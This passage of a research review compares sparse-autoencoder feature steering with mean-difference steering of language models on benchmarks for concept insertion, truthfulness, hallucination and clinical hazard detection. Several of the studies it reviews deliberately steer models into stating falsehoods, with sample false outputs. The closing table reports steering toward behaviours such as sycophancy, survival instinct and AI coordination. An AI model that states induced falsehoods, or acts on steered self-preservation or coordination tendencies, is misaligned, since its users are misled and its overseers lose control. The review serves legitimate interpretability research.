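If steering doesn't change the output probabilities, $K$ is 0. Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each. If steering changes these to 60% and 40%, $K$ is about 0.02, and if it changes them to 90% and 10%, $K$ is about 0.51. $K$ measures strength by the change in the output, so a short vector can count as stronger than a long one that has little effect on later layers.

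The result depends on which texts are used. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses neutral sentences from Wikipedia, so its $K$ measures a side effect. Two directions with the same $K$ on these sentences may still disrupt answers to factual questions by different amounts. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) averages over a separate set of contexts for each feature and divides by the size of the feature's effect to get the disturbance per unit of effect.

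The choice of texts can matter a lot for ablation. If a feature is never active on the neutral sentences, $K$ is exactly 0 when it is ablated, however much the model's answers change elsewhere. Adding a mean-difference vector shifts every token, including those in the neutral sentences. Matching the two methods on neutral text alone could therefore allow a much stronger ablation on factual questions, so the choice of measure can decide which method performs better.

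## Benchmarks on inserting a named concept

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment to compare SAE features and mean differences directly. It steered Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, toward 500 concepts at each of four layers. It tested whether steering can make a model bring up a topic, not whether the model's claims were true. Most later arguments about SAE steering start from its results.

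The concepts are text labels from Neuronpedia for features in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, so every concept comes with a feature that should represent it. For the mean difference, GPT-4o-mini generated 72 answers that included the concept, and Gemma generated 72 ordinary answers. Because different models generated the two sets, the direction may also contain differences in their writing styles.

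To test a method on a concept, Wu and colleagues gave the steered model ten general user requests and tried 14 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), relating to the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). They used five of the requests to pick the best strength and the other five to compute the final score. Each method therefore ran at its own best strength for each concept, which avoids the problem with comparing raw coefficients.

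The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

This formula gives a score of 0 to any answer that gets 0 on even one rating. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, steered Gemma with a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended sights in Beijing. The answer got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, an ordinary average of 1. Its harmonic mean is 0, because $1/I$ grows without limit as $I$ approaches 0. An answer with a 1 on every rating has the same ordinary average but a harmonic mean of $3/(1+1+1)=1$.

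### Steering and detection scores

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT fine-tuning | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
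| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen on labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the model's activations. The figure for full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

In steering, the mean difference beat the SAE features by 0.074, while prompting beat the mean difference by 0.655, nearly nine times as much. If the goal is only to get a topic into the answer, the choice between the two kinds of direction matters much less than the choice between steering and prompting. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts with instructions to make the model mention the concept even where it seemed out of context.

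The gap between the two directions was also larger at the earlier layer of each model, where the mean difference scored 0.297 against 0.177 (2B) and 0.322 against 0.191 (9B). At the later layer, the scores were 0.178 against 0.151 (2B) and 0.158 against 0.140 (9B). Counting ties as half a win, the mean difference won on 63% (2B) and 64% (9B) of concepts at the earlier layer, but only 55% and 52% at the later one.

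Neither direction steers nearly as well as the best single added vector. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also steers by adding one vector, but it trains that vector on the labelled examples to detect and produce the concept. It scored more than twice as high as the mean difference, so the low scores in the lower half of the table come largely from the choice of vector.

Detection scores predicted steering scores poorly. The probe direction was almost the best at detection but steered worse than the SAE features. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. The detection test may have been easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

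AxBench's design puts SAEs at some disadvantage. When a Neuronpedia label is wrong, the judge grades the feature on a concept it doesn't represent, while the mean difference is computed from fresh examples of whatever the label describes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean toward individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that the labels explain part of the SAEs' poor result. For the smaller model, they also had to steer the instruction-tuned version with SAEs trained on the base version. But they did use the better of two SAE steering methods, adding the decoder direction, which scored 0.165, compared with 0.088 for clamping the feature.

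### Were the features badly chosen?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many of the features in AxBench were never suitable for steering. Some features respond to particular words in the input, and others make the model write particular words. One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features that respond to input words are common in early layers and features that promote output words in late layers, but few features do both.

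To find the features that affect output, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction favours most. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and take the token from the list that ranks highest in the model's predictions. The output score is

$$S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{base}},\qquad P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

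where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to write one of the feature's own words. In a random sample of features from all layers, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60%.

They then repeated the AxBench test on the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Steering score, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
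|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, new run, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference, original run | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA, original run | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original run | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered features score about three times as high as those in the original run, but only part of that gain comes from the filter. Within the new run, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The unfiltered features also scored much higher than in the original run, presumably because Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and a different sample of instructions. They took the mean-difference scores from the original paper, so the table doesn't show which method would score higher under the new conditions.

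When the filter removes a weak feature, it also removes that feature's concept from the average, because each AxBench concept belongs to one feature. The filtered SAE score therefore covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the scores for the mean difference, LoRA and prompting also include the concepts on which SAE steering does badly.

Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the labels. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B with the tags users had given to posts from eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums on subjects such as cooking, law and physics. They required at least 50 posts per tag and a minimum output score, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, although most of the gap in the concept rating closed. The features put the topic into the answer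 nearly as reliably as a prompt did, but reduced fluency or relevance more. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, and nobody trained LoRA on the new tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work with than a long description of a feature, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen also present choosing a separate steering strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already done this for each concept.

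A bigger problem is that Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs, so the results measure how well SAE features steer toward concepts that the dictionary represents well. Someone who wants fewer false statements can't switch to a concept with a better feature. The method also needs labelled data, and the same tagged posts would have been enough to compute a mean difference for each tag, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run that comparison. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its own SAEs, so the good results may depend on the Gemma dictionaries.

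Still, the reply shows that the choice of feature matters. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench. The features their method selected did better than random ones even when both kept their old labels, and even without the output-score filter, which made only a modest difference. The AxBench average is a fair estimate for a feature picked by its public label but too low for a carefully chosen one. Neither reply settles whether a carefully chosen feature beats a mean difference for the same concept under the same judge.

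### Picking a good feature in advance

One obvious criterion for selecting a feature is how easily people can interpret it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from example texts and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench procedure on 100 features per SAE.

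More readable SAEs steered somewhat better. Kendall's rank correlation between readability and steering performance was 0.298, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.298, the more readable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token (0.54), and was not reliable in the densest. These figures compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether the most readable features within one dictionary are the best ones to steer with.

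Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the steering score rose from 0.133 without selection to 0.233 with Arad and colleagues' output score and 0.328 with the new measure. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 0.142, 0.255 and 0.289. This comparison favors the new measure, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of high-ranking features and kept the group that steered best for each SAE.

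They also report a correlation of −0.07 between readability and the percentage gain from selection, and conclude that the link with readability disappears after selection. The correlation does mean that readability doesn't predict how much selection will help. But among the selected features, readable ones could still steer better than obscure ones, because an SAE that already steers well has less to gain.

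Most of the selection methods described earlier rank features by their activations alone. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show why that can fail in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose two numbers in the model are always equal on natural prompts, and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone does nothing. No amount of data from natural prompts can reveal this, but an intervention that changes only one of the numbers can.

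Guo and colleagues propose estimating the effect of the intervention itself:

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the planned change to it, and $F$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. One backward pass computes the gradient $\nabla F$, which measures how sensitive $F$ is to a small change in each component of $H$.

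The tests covered four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks that included capitals, languages and birthplaces. For ablations of single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a probe. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it read only the final token, so it predicted zero effect for features that were active only on earlier tokens, and predictions of zero counted as wrong. In 28 comparisons among candidate features, the gradient identified the one with the largest steering effect 16 times, the original selection statistic did so 3 times, and the probe's coefficient did so once.

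In one of their examples, which involves a fact, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first for the task hardly changed this probability, but ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

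The gradient is also limited because it describes the effect of small changes. It was still accurate when Guo and colleagues steered at a feature's maximum natural activation, but at five times that level it was off by more than half for most features. AxBench's clamping test included strengths up to 100 times the maximum. At such strengths, the only dependable check is to steer with the feature and grade the output.

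Selection is no easier when researchers steer with many features at once. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, ranked features by four common activation-based scores and found that adding more of the top features eventually stopped helping and sometimes hurt. They also combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100, so the ranking was far from the best available. Random selection still isn't a good strategy, because the researchers could only tell which sets were better by testing them.

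Liu and colleagues blame feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features, some of which get low selection scores. They therefore add features whose decoder directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. This raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection score, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points.

### Comparisons outside AxBench

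The same experiments also compare SAEs with dense directions, and the SAEs do well. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column covers the four selection scores before similar features are added. In the knowledge-conflict task, the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Mean difference | Probe | SAE feature sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
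| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5–70.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.1–65.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.3–80.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5–59.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4–50.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3–73.8 |

The sets of SAE features beat the mean difference everywhere except on Gemma's knowledge conflicts, though sometimes by very little. Unlike the single features in AxBench, each set's vector sums many decoder directions, weighted by the features' average activations. It therefore resembles a mean difference with some components left out, which could explain the results if those components were mostly confounds.

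Another possible explanation is that the SAE vectors steered the model more strongly. On the sentiment task with Llama, the mean difference lowered the fluency score from 4.43 to 4.37, while the SAE sets lowered it to between 3.98 and 4.26. On Gemma, the fluency scores were much closer (4.52 for the mean difference and 4.44 to 4.51 for the SAE sets), and so were the success rates. Extra strength probably isn't the full explanation, because the SAE set with the highest success rate on Llama's sentiment task also kept the most fluency of the four.

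Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, also compared mean differences with single SAE features, using tasks that a program can check. The goal was to steer Gemma-2-9B to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, without instructing it to do so. The mean difference produced JSON in 97.6% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the best SAE feature and 67.1% for adding the word "JSON" to the prompt. Two other features, both with JSON-related labels on Neuronpedia, reached 25.6% and 0%.

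The two methods were nearly equal at producing lowercase answers, with 95.6% for the mean difference and 91.1% and 92.2% for two SAE features. An explicit instruction achieved only 80%. The labels of the two features referred to things like audio and punctuation, so a search for "lowercase" would have missed them. SAE steering did not match the mean difference on the JSON test, although Xie concludes overall that the two are equal at following instructions.

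On mathematical word problems, Xie found SAE steering better than the mean difference. A constant push made the model repeat single words, so Xie reduced the strength with each new token:

$$\alpha_t=\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

Here $t$ counts the tokens generated so far, and $\omega$ and $k$ control how fast the steering fades. In the maths experiments, the coefficient started at 400 or 600 and fell to about 1 within eight or nine tokens. By then the model had begun to reason step by step, and it continued with almost no further steering. Xie compares the effect to adding a guiding token to the prompt. In this case, steering can produce more correct answers by changing how the model approaches the problem.

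### Mentioning a topic and getting the facts right

No part of the AxBench score measures accuracy, so an entirely false answer can get full marks. The judge's instructions, which Arad and colleagues reprint, limit the instruction rating to whether the answer is on the same topic as the request, regardless of how informative it is. The fluency rating covers only the language.

In one example, Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma with a feature for Formula 1 and asked for the third verse of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". The model invented a verse about pole positions and starting grids and presented it as the real lyrics. The judge gave the answer 1 on all three ratings and so 1 overall, which is higher than most methods' average in AxBench. In another example, a feature for alcohol was active while the model translated "good evening" into French. It correctly answered "Bonsoir",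 added a warning about excessive drinking and scored 1.5. This answer scored higher because it was more on topic and mentioned alcohol more clearly, not because the translation was correct.

The tasks also differ in what a vector has to do. A model can bring up baseball with the same few words in answer to almost any question, so a constant push toward those words can work. True answers have no vocabulary in common, since the right words are "polar bear" for one question and "Toronto" for another. A truthfulness vector therefore has to make the model use whatever it knows about each question.

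This also affects the selection methods. The output score is higher for features that promote their own characteristic words, so using it to look for a truth feature might well turn up one that makes the model write "true" or "honest" more often. Wang and colleagues' measure doesn't depend on particular words, but a feature that makes the model more certain of a wrong answer would also score well on it.

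The general lessons about detection, labels and strength should carry over to steering for truthfulness, but the ranking of methods may not. Confounds in a mean difference matter more when steering toward truth than toward a mention of baseball, so a clean dictionary feature could be more useful for truthfulness than AxBench results suggest.

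## Direct comparisons on truthfulness and hallucination in text

AxBench does not measure factual accuracy, but other studies have compared SAE and dense steering on factual tasks. Two of them steer the model toward false statements, which makes their results harder to apply to steering toward true ones.

### Making models state falsehoods

He et al. compared their SAE-SSV method with four dense methods on Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models. They used TruthGen, a set of paired factual and counterfactual statements, and steered the models from factual toward hallucinated text. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output showed the target behaviour, so a success here is a false output. The table gives success rates in percent.

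| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-SSV | 34.1 | 31.7 | 27.2 |
| ITI | 31.2 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| CAA | 28.7 | 24.6 | 19.8 |
| RePe | 16.2 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Top PC | 14.9 | 12.2 | 10.6 |

RePe and Top PC steer along principal components, which are directions of greatest variation. SAE-SSV leads on all three models, by 2.9 points on Llama and by 7.1 and 5.8 points on the Gemma models.

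These numbers measure how easily each method induces falsehood. Under SAE-SSV, for example, one model produced the claim that the Hubble Space Telescope is underwater "to reduce space noise". A method that does this well may be poor at correcting false answers, because almost any change to a true answer makes it false, while correcting a false one requires the right answer, which the model may not have. Even a single vector can work much better in one direction than the other. CAA's hallucination vector had twice as much effect when added as when subtracted.

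It's also hard to tell how much falsehood the steering added, because the comparison has no results for the unsteered model. He et al. did measure an unsteered rate on TruthfulQA, where Llama-3.1-8B gave hallucinated answers to 32.4% of the questions. Steering with the SAE-SSV vector from TruthGen raised this to 48.9%. It also raised the share of incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant answers from 9.8% to 41.3%, an increase almost twice as large. He et al. didn't test the dense methods on TruthfulQA.

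SAE-SSV also makes more use of the labels than CAA, which stops at the difference of averages. SAE-SSV only starts from one, and then trains this vector $v$ for 100 steps to minimise

$$L=\lVert z'-\mu^+\rVert^2-\lVert z'-\mu^-\rVert^2+L_{\text{LM}}+\beta\lVert v\rVert_1,\qquad z'=z+v$$

Here $z$ is the list of feature activation levels for an example, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the averages for the target class and the opposite class. The term $L_{\text{LM}}$ penalises damage to the language, and the last term favours small weights. The first two terms look like a sophisticated objective, but they simplify to

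$$-2\,z'\cdot(\mu^+-\mu^-)+\text{constant}$$

Their gradient with respect to $v$ is always $-2(\mu^+-\mu^-)$, so they keep lengthening the vector along the difference of averages it started from. Any change of direction must come from the other two terms. This procedure doesn't need a dictionary, and one could train a dense vector with the same loss.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, also steer toward hallucination, but they keep the mean difference and use an SAE to edit it. Their method, SAE-RSV, computes

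$$v'=\alpha_1 v_{\text{mean}}-\alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}}+\alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}}$$

GPT-4o-mini classifies each feature that is more active on hallucinated examples as relevant or irrelevant to hallucination, based on the feature's text label. The irrelevant features form $v_{\text{noise}}$. For $v_{\text{useful}}$, the researchers search the dictionary for further features whose labels resemble those of the relevant ones. In the hallucination set, GPT-4o-mini classified 88 features as irrelevant and only 2 as relevant, and the search found 16 more.

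The researchers built their vectors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 50 pairs of multiple-choice examples and tested them on 50 open-ended questions. SAE-RSV produced hallucinations on 18% of the questions, compared with 10% for both CAA and LoRA fine-tuning, and 2% for both a probe direction and the unsteered model. Steering with SAE features alone produced them on 6%, so it did worse at inducing hallucination than CAA, the dense mean-difference method it was meant to improve on.

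With 50 questions, SAE-RSV's 18% is nine answers and CAA's 10% is five. Even if SAE-RSV succeeded on all five questions that CAA did, so that the methods differed on only four, a four-to-zero split in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight.

In the ablation, subtracting the noise vector from CAA raised the hallucination rate from 10% to 12%, or one extra answer. Adding the useful vector instead raised it to 16%. Most of the increase therefore came from adding features with labels such as "misinformation or incorrect beliefs", and little from removing confounds.

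The subtraction may have had a small effect because Wang, Wu and colleagues weight each noise feature by its average activation on the hallucinated examples, whereas its contribution to the mean difference depends on the gap between its averages on hallucinated and truthful examples. Suppose a punctuation feature averages 5.0 on hallucinated examples and 4.9 on truthful ones. It contributes only 0.1 units to the mean difference, but its weight in the noise vector is based on 5.0. Subtracting that vector can remove far more of the feature than the mean difference contained.

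When they tried 10, 50 and 1,000 training examples on sycophancy, the SAE's advantage over CAA stayed about the same. This also casts doubt on the idea that the SAE mainly removes sampling noise. If it did, the advantage should shrink as the training set grows, because averaging over more examples already reduces the noise.

The hallucination grades are questionable. In one example, the researchers describe CAA's output as accurate and count the attempt to induce hallucination as a failure. The output is right that Neverland is fictional, but it has the Spanish founding La Navidad in December 1493, on Columbus's second voyage, instead of December 1492, on his first.

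### Steering toward true answers

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, steer in the more useful direction. (This is a different group from the one behind SAE-SSV.) Their method, SRE, runs paired true and false prompts through Gemma-2-2b-it and encodes the activations at layer 10. It keeps two sets of features: $I^+$, which are active on some true prompts and never on false ones, and $I^-$, which are active on some false prompts and never on true ones. While the model writes, SRE changes the feature levels to

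$$z'_f=\begin{cases}z_f+k\,\bar z_f^{+}&f\in I^+\\0&f\in I^-\\z_f&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar z_f^{+}$ is the feature's average level on the true prompts and $k$ is the coefficient. It then decodes the result, without adding back the reconstruction error.

Under this strict rule, a feature that is very active on 99 true prompts and slightly active on one false prompt belongs to neither set. The rule becomes stricter with more data because each new prompt can disqualify a feature. SRE may therefore discard broad features related to truth and keep rare ones that happened to be active only on true prompts or only on false ones.

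The test used 200 TruthfulQA questions, with separate graders for truth and informativeness. ActAdd is an older dense method that takes its direction from a single pair of prompts.

| Method | True | Informative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.926 | 0.808 | 0.867 |
| ActAdd | 0.928 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| CAA | 0.932 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| SRE | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The paper calls the average "truthfulness", but most of its improvement came from informativeness. CAA raised the truth score by only 0.006, about one answer in 200. SRE raised it by 0.041, the clearest gain in actual truth for an SAE method over a mean difference in any of these studies. Still, its lead of 0.035 over CAA amounts to at most seven answers. He, Wang and colleagues chose the coefficient by trying values from 0 to 200 and do not describe using a separate set of questions to make that choice.

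SRE's lead also shrank when the researchers combined vectors for truthfulness, safety and fairness. It then scored 0.935 for truth, against 0.928 for CAA. The unsteered model already scored 0.926, so there was little room to improve. Other teams measured much lower TruthfulQA scores for Gemma 2 2B, so the graders or prompts here were probably lenient.

Besides using a dictionary, SRE switches off the $I^-$ features only where they are active, while CAA adds the same vector regardless of the activation. This selective removal could explain SRE's advantage. One could test this by adding the SRE features' decoder directions as a constant vector and measuring how much of the advantage remains.

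In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) run a model on a benchmark, record each sparse autoencoder feature's activation on the tokens the model generates, and correlate that activation with whether the answer was correct. They then steer with the most strongly correlated feature overall (CorrSteer-S), the most strongly correlated feature in each layer (CorrSteer-A), or only the CorrSteer-A features that also help on validation questions (CorrSteer-P). Each feature's steering coefficient is its average activation on correct answers.

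On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, steering made no difference. Gemma 2 2B answered 3.78% correctly without steering, between 3.68% and 3.80% with the three versions of CorrSteer, and 3.71% with the method labelled CAA. These differences are smaller than the 0.17 points by which the unsteered score varied between runs. The model probably doesn't know most of the answers, and Cho and colleagues conclude that CorrSteer amplifies existing behaviour instead of adding knowledge.

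On MMLU, CorrSteer-A raised accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%, and CAA raised it to 55.1%. The difference between the two methods is smaller than the variation between runs. Part of both gains may come from answering in the right format. The features selected for multiple-choice tasks largely concern structured output. When the model could answer in any form, features chosen on MMLU raised accuracy on the harder MMLU-Pro from 14.0% to 19.7%. In the main test, CorrSteer-A raised MMLU-Pro accuracy only from 30.4% to 30.9%.

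The CAA row probably doesn't represent dense steering. Cho and colleagues write that they adapted CAA and two SAE methods to "generation-time features" while preserving the "selection criteria" of each, but an ordinary mean difference has no features to select. The wording suggests that they used CAA's contrast between classes to choose SAE features. If so, the study compares ways of choosing features and has no dense baseline.

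### Clinical errors despite a strong internal signal

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model whose activations appeared to encode dangers that its answers often missed. They gave models 400 patient messages, of which 144 described a hazard such as a drug interaction, and asked for a recommendation. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct recommended urgent action in only 65 of those 144 cases. But a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

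The researchers tried four kinds of steering:

- Concept-bottleneck steering used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts. The researchers set the activation of 20 concepts related to each hazard to fixed values.
- SAE feature steering clamped the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in the cases Qwen had caught, or to twice that level.
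- Activation patching added the difference between the average activations for caught and missed hazards at layer 22.
- "Truthfulness separator vector" (TSV) steering added the same kind of difference at layer 23.

The last two are both mean-difference steering, despite their names. The table gives results at each method's best strength, with a random control for the concept bottleneck.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
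|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| TSV steering | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the mean-difference directions produced a net gain, and only at higher strengths. At a strength of 1, TSV steering corrected five answers and lost five that had been correct, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. At a strength of 5, TSV steering had a net gain of ten and the random direction had a net loss of six. The table reports results at a strength of 10, which was not tested with a random direction.

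The SAE was unusually poor, so this apparently decisive loss is weaker evidence against SAE steering than it seems. Basu and colleagues trained the SAE themselves on 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, fewer than four tokens for each of its 16,384 features. It was also hardly sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active per token.

It's also suspicious that clamping changed no results, even with random features. The procedure replaces the activation with an imperfect reconstruction, which would normally change at least a few answers. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. That may be right, but their mean-difference vectors also changed only one layer and did affect the output. The comparison isn't exact because the vectors were applied later in the network, but a technical fault in the SAE test seems at least as likely as compensation by later layers.

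The positive result for the mean difference also needs caution. The researchers tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they used to compute it. The table leaves out the 256 harmless cases, so a vector that made Qwen send every patient to hospital would get a perfect score. The program that scored the answers also marked many hazards as missed when Qwen had caught them, because it searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and didn't count advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A better version counted only 39 missed hazards instead of 79, so some of the vector's apparent corrections may just be changes of wording.

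Even the near-perfect internal signal may be partly an artefact. The cases were 200 vignettes that a physician wrote for the study, of which 132 were hazards, and 200 real patient messages, of which only 12 were. A probe that could only tell vignettes from real messages would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. So the study probably overstates how well the model's activations encode hazards and how often its responses fail to reflect that information.

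### Dictionaries compared at equal output change

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, controlled steering strength better than any of the studies above. Their method, S2S, trains the features at each layer to predict the features at the next. They compared it with seven other kinds of dictionary on eight models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-2B.

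The steering vector for truth was the difference between average feature activations on correct and incorrect answers to 491 TruthfulQA questions, and it was added at every layer. Its strength was set on another 163 questions so that steering with each dictionary changed the output by the same KL divergence, 0.05 nats per token. This is about the same as changing the probabilities of two equally likely tokens to 65% and 35%. The test was the gain in multiple-choice accuracy (MC1) on the remaining 163 questions.

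S2S had the largest gain on all eight models. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, it gained 0.550, compared with 0.331 for a standard SAE. The paper doesn't give a unit for these gains, and neither obvious interpretation makes sense.

If the gains are fractions, 0.550 means 55 percentage points, or about 90 more correct answers out of 163. That would be far larger than any TruthfulQA gain from the dense methods described earlier, and it would come from a small change in output. If the gains are in percentage points, 0.550 is less than one more correct answer per run. Kaneko and colleagues averaged five runs, or 815 graded answers, so the average gain can only change in steps of about 0.12 points. It could be 0.49 or 0.61, but not 0.55. Until the unit is clear, the results can at most support a ranking of dictionaries.

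They also can't show whether any of the dictionaries beats a mean difference, because the study has no dense steering baseline. The "dense control" in the appendix is another dictionary, trained to predict the next layer's full activation instead of its features.

Kaneko and colleagues also measure each gain from a model in which the dictionaries have already replaced the activations at every layer. In GPT-2 Large, this replacement alone changed the output on web text by 0.083 nats, more than the 0.05 they allow for steering, and raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 6.8%. A mean-difference vector doesn't require this replacement, so a fair test would compare both methods with the original model and include the damage from the replacement in the dictionaries' results.

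### Why an SAE method might win

An SAE method may beat a mean-difference direction because of its feature dictionary, but it may also have had extra training on labels or more settings to tune, or the metric may measure something other than truthfulness.

The ablation that comes closest to isolating the dictionary is in Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They encode each example's activation, keep the $k$ features whose average activation differs most between the two classes, set the others to zero, decode, and add the reconstruction error back. Then they compute an ordinary mean difference from the filtered activations. In the notation used earlier, with $S$ for the features they keep, the result is

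$$v=\sum_{f\in S}\Delta z_f\,d_f+\Delta e$$

This vector is the original mean difference minus the contribution of the discarded features. It uses the same examples, layer and averaging, with no further training, so any difference in steering should come from the filter, apart from differences in strength.

Zhao and colleagues name truthfulness and hallucination as especially sensitive to noise, but neither is among their six behaviours. The closest is sycophancy. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of answers that show the target behaviour, for Llama-3.1-8B on 50 prompts per behaviour. The last column gives the range over four values of $k$, from 1,000 to 10,000 features out of 131,072.

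| Behaviour | Mean difference | Filtered mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 38 | 36–46 |
| Refusal | 34 | 26–32 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 20–26 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 18–22 |
| Myopic reward | 2 | 4–10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 10–18 |

The filter improved results on sycophancy at every value of $k$, by two to five answers out of 50, but worsened them on refusal at every value. Averaged over all behaviours and values of $k$, the filtered vector scored 21.8, against 19.7 for the plain mean difference. The same filter lowered the average for probe directions from 17.3 to 14.1. So the dictionary seems to help a mean difference slightly at best, and it doesn't help probes.

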